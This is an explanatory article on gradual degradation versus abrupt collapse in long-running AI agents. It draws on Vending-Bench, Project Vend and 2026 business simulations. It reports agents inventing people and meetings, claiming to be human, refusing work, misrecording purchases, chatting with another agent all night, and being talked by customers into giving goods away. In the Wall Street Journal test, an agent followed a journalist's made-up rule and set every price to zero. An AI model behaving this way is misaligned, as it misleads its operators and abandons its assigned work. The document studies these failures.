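# Gradual degradation and abrupt collapse in long-running AI agents

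## What is the difference between gradual degradation and abrupt collapse?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, without a person approving each one. When researchers leave agents running for thousands of steps, the agents' work often goes wrong, either gradually or abruptly. In gradual degradation, the agent still functions but performs worse over many steps or days. For example, an agent running a shop may earn less, leave shelves half empty and let its plans go out of date. In abrupt collapse, the agent loses most of its ability to function within a few steps. Some collapses are meltdowns, in which the agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. It may repeat one action endlessly or pursue an emergency that does not exist.

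Someone monitoring an agent has time to step in during a slow decline, but a collapse may be over before the next check. A short trial may also reveal a slow decline, but it will not reveal a collapse that usually comes in the fourth month. Real runs are harder to sort into the two patterns than the definitions suggest. The classification can change with what is measured and how often, and a graph of one run can look very different from a graph of the average across runs.

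### What a long-running agent consists of

A language model reads and writes text, and it keeps nothing between calls. To make an agent, a program calls the model in a loop, each time sending the instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as sending an email or checking a bank balance. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. A run is one continuous execution of this loop, from its start until the agent finishes, fails or someone stops it.

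In a long run, the record outgrows the context window, the text the model can read at any one step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its engineering guidance that an agent in a loop keeps producing data that might matter later, so something has to select what goes into the limited window. The selection can be as crude as keeping only the most recent text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business, gave the model the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, along with a scratchpad and two databases for notes. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had agents run online shops for a simulated year. It let the record grow to 120,000 tokens, then deleted the oldest exchanges until it had freed about 60,000. It kept no summary of the deleted text, so agents could also keep up to 20 notes outside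 the window. Over 90 runs, the benchmark made 1,495 deletions, about 17 per run, and one of the 18 models never wrote a note.

An agent in its sixth month therefore works from recent text and whatever notes it made. Degradation and collapse happen to the system of model, program and notes as a whole, and changing only the program can move the point of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks inside a better program. The survey also distinguishes a long horizon from a long context. The horizon is the length of a task in dependent steps (or, in a simulation, in days). A task can have thousands of dependent steps even if the model reads only a little text at each one.

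An agent that repairs a software bug is done when the tests pass, and it is usually scored once, as a success or a failure. Running a shop has no such end point. Fan and colleagues take this distinction between episodic and continuing tasks from reinforcement learning, and they stop their shops after 365 days only because a study needs a cutoff. Performance on a continuing task can be measured every day of the run, which is why so much of the evidence on how agents decline comes from simulated businesses.

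### Markers, terminal events and hazard

A marker is a quantity, such as daily profit, that researchers measure repeatedly during a run to track the agent's performance. The terminal event is what they count as the end of the run's working life, and it differs between benchmarks. Backlund and Petersson end a run when the agent has failed to pay its daily fee for ten days in a row, and they separately record the day of the last sale. The online shops go bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. In EnterpriseArena, a simulation in *Procedural Graphs* (2026), the agent manages a small lender's finances for up to 132 months, and the run ends as soon as cash drops below zero.

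A run can end in collapse even when its performance measures are good. In EnterpriseArena, a bankrupt run can still have a positive lifetime average score. In the online shops, an agent can sell at a profit and still go bankrupt, because revenue goes into a platform wallet and the agent has to transfer it to the bank. On 66 of the 177 days when a shop's bank account was overdrawn, the wallet already held enough to cover the overdraft.

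The hazard is the chance that a run fails in the next step or day, given that it has not failed yet. If T is the step at which a run fails, then

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

and the chance of getting through the first t steps is the product (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this definition to a 20-step game in which an agent can end its run at any step. The hazard is a separate matter from the shape of the decline. Runs can collapse abruptly under a constant hazard, which means that an old run is no more fragile than a new one, or under a hazard that climbs with age.

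A run that was still working when observation ended is called censored, because any failure would come after the data end. If failure means bankruptcy, 80 of the 90 online-shop runs are censored. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), a proposal for forecasting agent failures, says analysts must not discard such runs. In a made-up example with five runs, one fails on day 20, the operator switches off a healthy one on day 50, one fails on day 80 and two carry on. Leaving out the switched-off run gives a survival rate past day 80 of 2 in 4, or 50%. Counting it as a failure gives 2 in 5, or 40%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each run for as long as it was observed. Four of five runs got past day 20, and two of the three still under observation got past day 80, so estimated survival is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%.

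### Abrupt by which clock, and in which quantity?

Whether a fall counts as abrupt depends on the spacing of the readings. If there is one reading before a fall and one after it, we know only that the fall took no longer than the gap between them. EnterpriseArena advances in monthly steps, so a three-week decline would look abrupt there, while a log of single messages might show the same decline as gradual. The choice of unit matters too, because agents work at different speeds. In the online shops, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 1,023 tool calls in the simulated year and GPT-5.6 Sol made 3,668. A breakdown lasting 30 tool calls would take about eleven days for Claude Opus 4.7 and three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

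The choice of what to plot matters at least as much. Suppose an agent has $500 in the bank and pays a daily fee of $2, as at the start of *Vending-Bench*, and then stops doing anything. Its count of useful actions drops to zero that day. Sales continue until the machine is empty, perhaps for a week or two. If nobody collects the cash from the machine, the bank balance falls by $2 a day and reaches zero after 250 days, and the bankruptcy rule would end the run only about ten days later. A chart of the balance alone would show a gradual decline over most of a year, even though the agent stopped working on the first day.

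Something close to this happened in the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that Backlund and Petersson report. Within about 18 simulated days, the agent declared its business closed and stopped operating the machine. It still had $476 of its original $500, so measured by money, the loss was less than 5%.

### Three curves that look alike

Graphs of agent performance tend to slope downwards, and writers describe quite different graphs with the same words (decay, degradation, collapse). Three kinds need keeping apart:

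- The course of one run: a marker from a single run, plotted against time.
- The average course: the mean of that marker over many runs, plotted against time.
- The success curve: the share of tasks that an agent completes, plotted against the length or difficulty of the task.

Only a run's own results over time show directly whether it declined or collapsed, because averaging across runs can make sudden stops look like a gradual decline. Suppose every run earns $20 a day until it stops for good, and each day it has a 1% chance of stopping. After t days, the share of runs still working is 0.99ᵗ, so the average income is 20 × 0.99ᵗ dollars a day. This average falls smoothly to $10 at day 69 and about $7.30 at day 100, although no run declined before it stopped. At day 69, about half the runs still earn $20 and the rest earn nothing.

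A group of runs that each lost 1% of their income every day would produce exactly the same average, but the spread between runs would differ. At day 69, the standard deviation is $10 among the runs that stop suddenly and zero among the runs that erode together. Another check is to line the runs up by the day they failed instead of the day they started. The runs that stop suddenly then show a flat $20 until they fail and nothing afterward.

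Averaging only over runs that are still going, as Fan and colleagues do in their charts of assets over the year, also misleads, because it leaves out the failures. In the invented example, that average stays at $20 forever. It can even rise when a run fails. If nine shops hold ¥200,000 each and a tenth holds nothing, the mean is ¥180,000. When the tenth goes bankrupt and leaves the chart, the mean jumps to ¥200,000, though no shop has earned anything. (The year-end averages in the same study do include the bankrupt runs.) Similarly, Backlund and Petersson found that average tool use fell over time for their two best models, and they attribute most of the fall to the shrinking number of runs still in progress. They also found long idle stretches inside individual runs of one of the two, o3-mini, so the decline was not entirely due to runs ending.

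The remedy is to compare each run with itself. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) did this for a different marker, the misaligned messages that agents sent while trading with one another. The odds of such a message fell by roughly 10% per 30 simulated days overall, and by about 11% within single runs. Because the odds also fell within runs, the early bankruptcy of the worst-behaved agents cannot fully explain the decline.

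A curve of success rates across tasks does not show whether an agent fails gradually or abruptly during a single task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on a tool-using task at lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Seven of them succeeded every time at two steps, and none completed more than a third of the 16-step tasks. The study describes this result as degradation and collapse, but each point on its curve is the final score on tasks of one length, so the failed 16-step attempts could have gone wrong bit by bit or at a single step. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) also reports a sharp shift from reliable success to failure, which appears as the task involves more facts to keep track of and more dependencies between them. An agent just past that boundary could still fail slowly. The study's step-by-step records are more informative about timing, showing that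 the agent's picture of the situation usually went wrong before it made its first invalid move.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, plots the chance of success against the time a human needs for the task. The philosopher Toby Ord first found that a constant hazard per minute fitted METR's data well, which would give each agent a half-life. In 2026 he concluded instead that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot settle how the hazard changes within a task, because tasks differ from one another. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure at every step and the other half 1%. The overall failure rate is 5.5% at the first step, 3.5% among runs that have survived ten steps and 1.5% among those that have survived thirty. It falls because runs of the hard tasks tend to fail early,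 even though the risk within each task stays constant. The same METR-style curve can even be compatible with a hazard that rises inside every task. Zhao argues that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to separate these cases and, better still, the same task at several lengths.

### Mixed cases

Many runs combine the two patterns. A slow decline can end a run abruptly when it crosses a limit. That limit may be a rule of the simulation, in which case the rule partly determines when the run ends. A sudden error can also lead to slow losses. If an agent running a shop overwrites a supplier's address in its notes with a wrong one, the mistake takes a single step, but the shop keeps selling its remaining stock, and income falls gradually as each product runs out.

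One run of Qwen3.5-Plus in the online shops contains both sequences. The agent opened four stores on 1 January and within days had spent about three fifths of its ¥100,000 on stock. By 22 January its cash, including sales revenue not yet paid out, was ¥38,429. Most of that early drop was money spent on stock, which the cash figure does not include. The stock then sold too slowly, and storage costs rose from ¥74 a day in late January to ¥426 in early May. Cash fell to ¥19,198 by 1 April and ¥216 by 1 May, and the bank balance fell below zero on 2 May. The agent closed three of its four stores shortly before the ten-day limit ran out but recovered too little, and the run ended in bankruptcy on 11 May. Under EnterpriseArena's rule it would have ended nine days earlier.

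The terminal event in this run has an exact date, and the marker shows four months of erosion. Yet Fan and colleagues trace the failure to two days of buying in January and find no late shock to explain it. Calling the run either gradual or abrupt would leave out part of that history. Joint models account for both the erosion and the terminal event by fitting the marker's course and the time of the event together.

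## How did the first agents put in charge of a shop fail?

Some of the earliest detailed records of agents running a shop come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson, published the Vending-Bench simulation in February 2025, and from March the company helped Anthropic run a real shop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge. The models in these records include OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Agents today run on far stronger models, so these records are more useful for learning how a run can go wrong than how often it does.

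### A simulated vending machine

The agent in Vending-Bench starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve product slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and orders from them by email, and GPT-4o writes their replies. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive. The agent has no direct access to the machine, so it instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the slots, set prices and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather, the weekday and the month.

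Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, except for one tool that skips to the next morning. A run can last up to 2,000 messages, with no fixed number of days, so an agent that does little each day gets further through the calendar. An o3-mini run got furthest, reaching day 222. "Memory" in the table below means the 30,000-token context window. Backlund and Petersson report five runs per model, most of which took five to ten hours of real time. They scored each run by its final net worth: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did it for five hours.

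| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean day sales stopped | Share of run before sales stopped | Mean day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 82.2% | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 80.3% | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 | 100% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 43.8% | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 73.2% | 57 |
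| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 42.4% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 12.9% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 55.7% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 15.8% | 111 |

Few runs ended close to their model's mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs. The other two ended lower, one with $476 and the other with no more than $500, so the three good runs must have averaged at least $3,370 to produce the mean in the table. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run and failed within a few days in the other four, without selling anything. Six of the nine models made no sales in at least one run.

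The column for the day sales stopped averages real breakdowns together with runs that were cut off while sales continued. The human's run was cut off on day 67, when the five hours ran out, as was the run of any agent still selling at its 2,000th message. The share of the run before sales stopped helps to distinguish breakdowns from runs that were cut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold for about four fifths of an average run, while Claude 3.5 Haiku sold for about an eighth and then went on sending messages.

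### Runs that broke down

In the 18-day Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent never got its stock into the machine. It also misread the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees, so it believed the business was less than a day from failure when it was still solvent. At message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts. Three messages later it emailed an executive team that did not exist, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, which the agent reported as an unauthorised charge at message 311 and as a cybercrime at message 359, in an email addressed to the FBI. At message 391 it refused to continue.

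The program kept prompting it until message 1,076. The agent went from looking for emergency help to refusing all work in about 200 messages, less than a fifth of the run, and did no business in the remaining 685.

The worst o3-mini run broke down more quietly. After spending a long time trying to reach someone who could sort out a delivery, the agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences. At message 758, for example, it wrote that it would now move to the next day. The program acts only on calls in a set format, so it just sent the standard prompt to continue. The agent replied with almost the same sentence, and this exchange repeated for about 1,300 messages, until the run hit its limit. Only tool calls move the simulated clock, so the date presumably never changed during this time. A chart of net worth by day would not show this part of the run, which took up about 65% of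 its messages.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku still had working tools but used them to pursue a dispute with its supplier. It checked the storeroom once, before a delivery had arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's. After 77 days of fees it was demanding $30,926.50, and it later raised its estimate of the damage to $54,520.50. The agent stopped doing useful work after that one mistaken check. Its bank balance, however, fell by $2 a day, or $248 over the 124 days it eventually listed in its complaint, which on its own would look like gradual degradation.

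### Runs that drifted

Other runs got worse with no obvious break. On average, o3-mini's net worth rose early, levelled off and then fell, because sales had stopped but the fee continued. During the idle stretches of its best run, the agent moved from one day to the next without restocking or writing to suppliers. It became active again between these stretches, so its attention seems to have come and gone rather than steadily declined. The effect on its net worth appeared only later, when the machine ran empty.

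The second-shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run drifted in a different way. Sales were poor because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other business models. These steps would have made sense for someone opening a second machine, but they did not get the first one stocked.

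Even the most successful run had a flaw of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to one routine throughout: it checked its balance, wrote up the day, ordered stock and had the sub-agent fill the machine. It tracked average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier. But when the machine ran low, it tended to order new goods even though it had stock in the storeroom, so unsold products piled up. It also never reread the long summaries it wrote each day. The overstocking didn't lower its score, because net worth counts unsold goods at the price paid for them. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with, and it was a different Sonnet run.

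A shortage of money does not seem to explain the idleness, because an agent given more money had more time but mostly did not use that time to sell. Backlund and Petersson tested this with GPT-4o mini by changing the daily fee and the starting balance. With a fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. With no fee, the agent sold no more than it had at $2, and it seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. A starting balance of $2,500 raised sales only slightly, with a lot of variation between runs.

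### A delivery that had not arrived

Backlund and Petersson traced most of the breakdowns to the same small misunderstanding. When the agent places an order, the supplier's confirmation gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine. But the goods may not come until later that day, in which case the sub-agent finds nothing in the storeroom and reports an error.

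The agents could have solved the problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storeroom again a few hours later. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided there had been a system failure, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided its supplier was dishonest. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, writing at message 1,729 that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

This trigger may explain why so many runs failed so early. An agent faces it with its first order, before it has sold anything, and with every later order. If this explanation is right, the risk of failure depended more on deliveries than on how long the agent had been running. This is an inference, because Backlund and Petersson describe the pattern from reading traces and do not count how many runs began to fail this way. The trigger also depends on the simulation giving agents a delivery date but no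 time.

Runs rarely recovered from the error, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed and that it could not go on. It produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages, and at message 970 it begged for any task at all, offering to search for cat videos. By message 1,002 it was narrating itself in the third person, as a character in a story who decided to check its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that an email it had already seen was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It realised that the goods had arrived, had the sub-agent restock the machine, and made some sales.

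The agent had been out of action for more than 800 messages, about two fifths of its allowance. An observer at message 700 could reasonably have recorded a permanent collapse. Any analysis that uses the last sale as the terminal event has this problem, because nobody can tell that a sale was the last until the run is over.

### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

Language models often do worse when they have more text to read, and an agent's text grows until it reaches the 30,000-token limit. Backlund and Petersson reasoned that if this growth caused the failures, sales should stop before the text reached the limit. For seven of the nine models, the average day of the last sale came after the average day on which the limit was reached, by between 2 days (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 51 days (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167,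 where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation, and in their abstract they go further, suggesting that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits".

Nine pairs of averages are too few to support a firm conclusion. With that many, a correlation of 0.167 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.56 and 0.75. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which made its last sale on day 25 on average and filled its memory on day 111, far from the pattern of the other eight models. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. There is some reason to exclude it, because its row probably describes a single run. Its mean and lowest net worth are identical to the cent, and its mean and lowest number of units sold are both 118.

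However, a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory stops sales. An agent that sends more messages per simulated day fills its memory and hits the 2,000-message limit on earlier days, so the two dates would move together even if a full memory did no harm. The averages also don't show whether the runs in which memory filled first were the first to fail. A much better test would compare, within each run, the number of messages sent before memory filled with the number sent before sales stopped.

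The timing argument also has a gap. The figures count against too much text as the cause of the failures, but they don't rule out forgetting. Once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so the agent starts to lose information when its input stops growing. If forgetting caused the failures, they would come after that point, as most of them did.

Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. Those with 10,000 tokens also declined over time, and agents used their note-taking tools about equally at every size. The experiment covered one small model with five runs per setting, but it suggests that a larger memory would not have prevented these agents from failing.

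### Project Vend

The real shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose and priced the stock, kept notes on its finances and took requests from staff over Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

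The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, TIME reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, a chart of net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025 shows a decline after a large purchase of metal cubes, a brief recovery and then a sharp drop. Anthropic explains only the steepest fall, which it attributes to the cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others joined in. According to TIME, Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss.

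How abrupt this loss looks depends on the accounting. Vending-Bench values unsold stock at its wholesale price, so by its method buying the cubes would not have changed net worth that day. The loss would have appeared gradually, as each cube sold too cheaply. Anthropic attributes the drop to the purchase, which suggests its chart values stock differently. Either way, the agent made its mistake quickly, by buying and pricing the cubes without any research.

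Between the steep drops, the shop lost money through routine decisions. Staff talked Claudius into discount codes and free items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It raised a price in response to demand only once that month, by 45 cents. When an employee asked why it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

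None of this is gradual degradation in the strict sense, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius was a better shopkeeper in the first week than in the fourth. A falling balance can come from an agent that is getting worse or from one that was bad at the job all along. Telling them apart requires looking at the rate of loss, but here the loss from the cube purchase is large enough to hide any trend.

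### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

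The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described an imaginary meeting with the security team, in which someone told it that it had been modified, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic writes that it does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

This breakdown was abrupt and lasted about a day out of five weeks. Anthropic mentions no loss of money from it, so someone following only the net worth might have missed it. It ended much like the Gemini 2.0 Flash run, where the agent also recovered after noticing a date. But Gemini's agent had found out something true about its delivery, while Claudius went back to work because of an invented meeting. Two cases are not enough to say how agents recover, but they suggest that an agent may come out of a breakdown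 without having understood it, in which case the original fault may still be there.

### Seven machines in other offices

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and companies close to the industry. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says the machines, run by six different language models, had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 users. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff stepped in regularly. Customers at most sites tried to trick the agents several times a day, so conditions were harsher than in an ordinary shop.

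Some huge paper losses built up within minutes. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone questioned the promotion, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The shop's finances nearly collapsed, but the agent stayed coherent and kept using its tools, so it did not collapse by the definitions used here.

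Andon Labs also describes a slower change, in which many models wrote in an increasingly grand and urgent style as they read their own messages and those of other agents. In extreme cases the urgency became so strong that the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. In one deployment, an agent acting as chief executive was waiting for staff to process some refunds, which only humans could do. After little more than half an hour without an answer, it was writing about the "annihilation" of its "empire" and filling its task list with meaningless entries.

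If this is typical, a gradual change would lead up to a breakdown, and warning signs would appear in the text before they appeared in the sales figures. The evidence is thin. Andon Labs writes only that the behaviour "seemingly grows over time", and gives no measurements of the language and no count of the runs in which it interfered with work. The company did find that a reminder of the profit goal, from its own staff or a friendly customer, helped bring an agent back on track.

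### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic kept its shop open and ran it with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 (released in May 2025) and later Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). In December it published a second instalment of *Project Vend* (2025), reporting that the shop had expanded to New York and London and that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

Several of the changes targeted particular mistakes from the first phase. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before placing an order, and use software to track customers and orders. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

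A second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash and made chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange they said the session had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. Firmer instructions eventually stopped these conversations.

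It is hard to tell which change improved the shop's results. Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, with no clean break between phases, and its staff were growing tired of pressing the agent for bargains. The company thinks the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive. The second phase also overlaps with the Andon Labs report, in which some of the agents trade as Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius gave its shop, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

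An outside test by the Wall Street Journal went worse. In mid-November 2025 the newspaper put a vending machine run by an AI agent in its newsroom. The agent began with $1,000 and at first refused outlandish requests, Futurism reports, but its resistance weakened once some 70 journalists could talk to it. One of them told the agent it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. It set every price to zero, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). By the Journal's own account, carried by To Vima, the business was bankrupt after three weeks. Income stopped in a single step, but the agent was working as before. It had followed a customer's instruction, and one correct instruction would have restored the prices.

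Andon Labs drew on its real deployments for a second version of the simulation, which lasts a full year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds suppliers who act against the agent. Petersson has become much more positive about the original machine. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He is a founder describing his own product, and he gave no figures.

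The same article describes a trial in which an Andon Labs agent had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists sent it requests. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, a mistake similar to the one the Vending-Bench agents made with their deliveries. The night before the conference it ordered everything at once, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson attributed the failures to too many requests arriving at once, which can happen as easily in a short run as in a long one.

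## How do newer models lose money in year-long business simulations?

The 2025 records cover only a few runs, by models that have since been replaced. Simulations published in 2026 test newer models in enough runs to count how often each outcome occurs. In most of these simulations, the typical agent keeps shipping orders and paying bills until the last simulated day. But it earns much less than it could, or loses money, because it bought too much stock early on, didn't change its prices or relied on old figures. Bankruptcy is uncommon in two of the simulations and normal in another, and much of that difference comes from how the simulations are built.

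Most of the evidence comes from four studies. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues had agents run up to four online shops for a year. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each run by a different agent. EnterpriseArena, the simulated lender mentioned earlier, comes from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a cross-border wholesale shop that competed with other sellers.

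| Simulation | Runs | What ends a run early | Ended early | Losses among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues: online shops, 365 days | 90 (18 models) | Ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance | 10 (11%) | Of the 14 models with no bankruptcies, 2 finished below their starting money on average |
| CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues: eight rival companies, 500 days | 216 company outcomes (8 models and one fixed rule) | Cash below zero | 16 (7%) | At least 129 of 200 companies finished worth less than at the start |
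| EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues: a lender, 132 months | Five per model (11 models) | Cash below zero in any month | About four in five | Few; survivors finished well above their starting cash on average |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues: a wholesale shop | 150 (15 models) | Main results count losses, not bankruptcies | – | 51% of all runs finished below the starting $80,000 |

### Why the failure rates differ so much

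Some simulations have stricter bankruptcy rules than others. E-Commerce Bench ends a run only after ten consecutive mornings with a negative bank balance, which happened in 10 of the 90 runs. If one such morning had been enough, 17 runs (19%) would have gone bankrupt. One run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 overdrawn mornings but avoided bankruptcy because they never came ten in a row.

The simulations also differ in what happens when an agent is idle. An agent in E-Commerce Bench that never opened a shop would have no running costs, so it would finish the year with its original ¥100,000. Three of the 18 models averaged less than that. In CEO Arena, if an agent fails to commit a decision in its weekly window, its previous policy stays in place and the company keeps operating. The lender in EnterpriseArena eventually runs out of money if nobody acts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose to do nothing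 in 99.1% of months there, and its companies lasted 43 months on average. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, never raised any money and lasted 38. Four of the five models with no surviving runs averaged between 43 and 50 months, so most of them lasted little longer than a company whose agent did almost nothing. The date of bankruptcy is therefore a better measure of how long the lender can survive without intervention than of when its agent went wrong.

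EnterpriseArena also contains a downturn. Its interest rates, growth figures and market conditions follow a fixed path taken from 11 years of real data, and Han and colleagues found that most failures occurred around months 40 to 60, when conditions turned from favourable to adverse. Because every run meets the downturn in the same months, we would expect the failure rate to peak then even if the agents were no worse in month 50 than in month 5.

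Han and colleagues report a survival rate of 16%, but the rates they list for the 11 models average 19%. Without Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 of 50 runs survived, which matches the 16% figure. Gemini's listed rate of 50% is impossible with five runs, so that model was probably run a different number of times. The four Llama and Mistral models, which are older, survived one of their 20 combined runs, but GPT-5.4 survived none of its runs.

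Finally, the studies value unsold stock differently. CEO Arena and Business Arena count it at a reduced price, while E-Commerce Bench leaves it out. If an agent spends ¥60,000 on goods in the first week, it shows a loss of part of that sum under the first method and all of it under the second. Fan and colleagues rank models on solvency by their largest fall in total assets from a peak, so a shop that stocks up in January and then sells everything still shows a large fall. These figures are therefore weak evidence of slow erosion.

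The number of actions an agent takes in a simulated year varies widely between benchmarks. In a comparison of designs, Fan and colleagues estimate about 500 actions in YC-Bench, which simulates a year at a startup, and about 700 in MerchantBench, which simulates a year of online selling. They estimate about 1,000 in RetailBench, which simulates 180 days at a supermarket, and 3,000 to 6,000 in Vending-Bench 2, the year-long successor to Vending-Bench. If each action is a chance to make an error, an agent has roughly 6 to 12 times as many chances in a year of Vending-Bench 2 as in a year of YC-Bench. The comparison covers only the benchmarks' designs, not how their runs ended.

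### Ten bankruptcies in 90 years of shopkeeping

Four models account for all ten bankruptcies in E-Commerce Bench. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus failed in four of its five runs, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in two each. GPT-5.5 still finished third on average assets, with ¥702,000 across all five runs. If its two bankrupt runs ended with roughly nothing, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million, nearly twelve times the starting money. The bankrupt runs took place in the same simulated world and lost everything within three weeks.

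Both of its failed runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue arrived. In one of them, the bank balance on 3 January was already too low to cover a day's operating costs. The platform holds each order's payment for nine days after shipping, and no run in the study had anything to withdraw before day 15. Once the balance went negative in the first week or so, the ten-day count was almost certain to run out before money from a sale could save the shop.

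This is the fastest failure in the 2026 data, but it can hardly be called a collapse of the agent, because Fan and colleagues describe no incoherent behaviour in these runs. The shop spent its money on stock and set-up costs before it could earn any, and the payment rules then caused it to fail.

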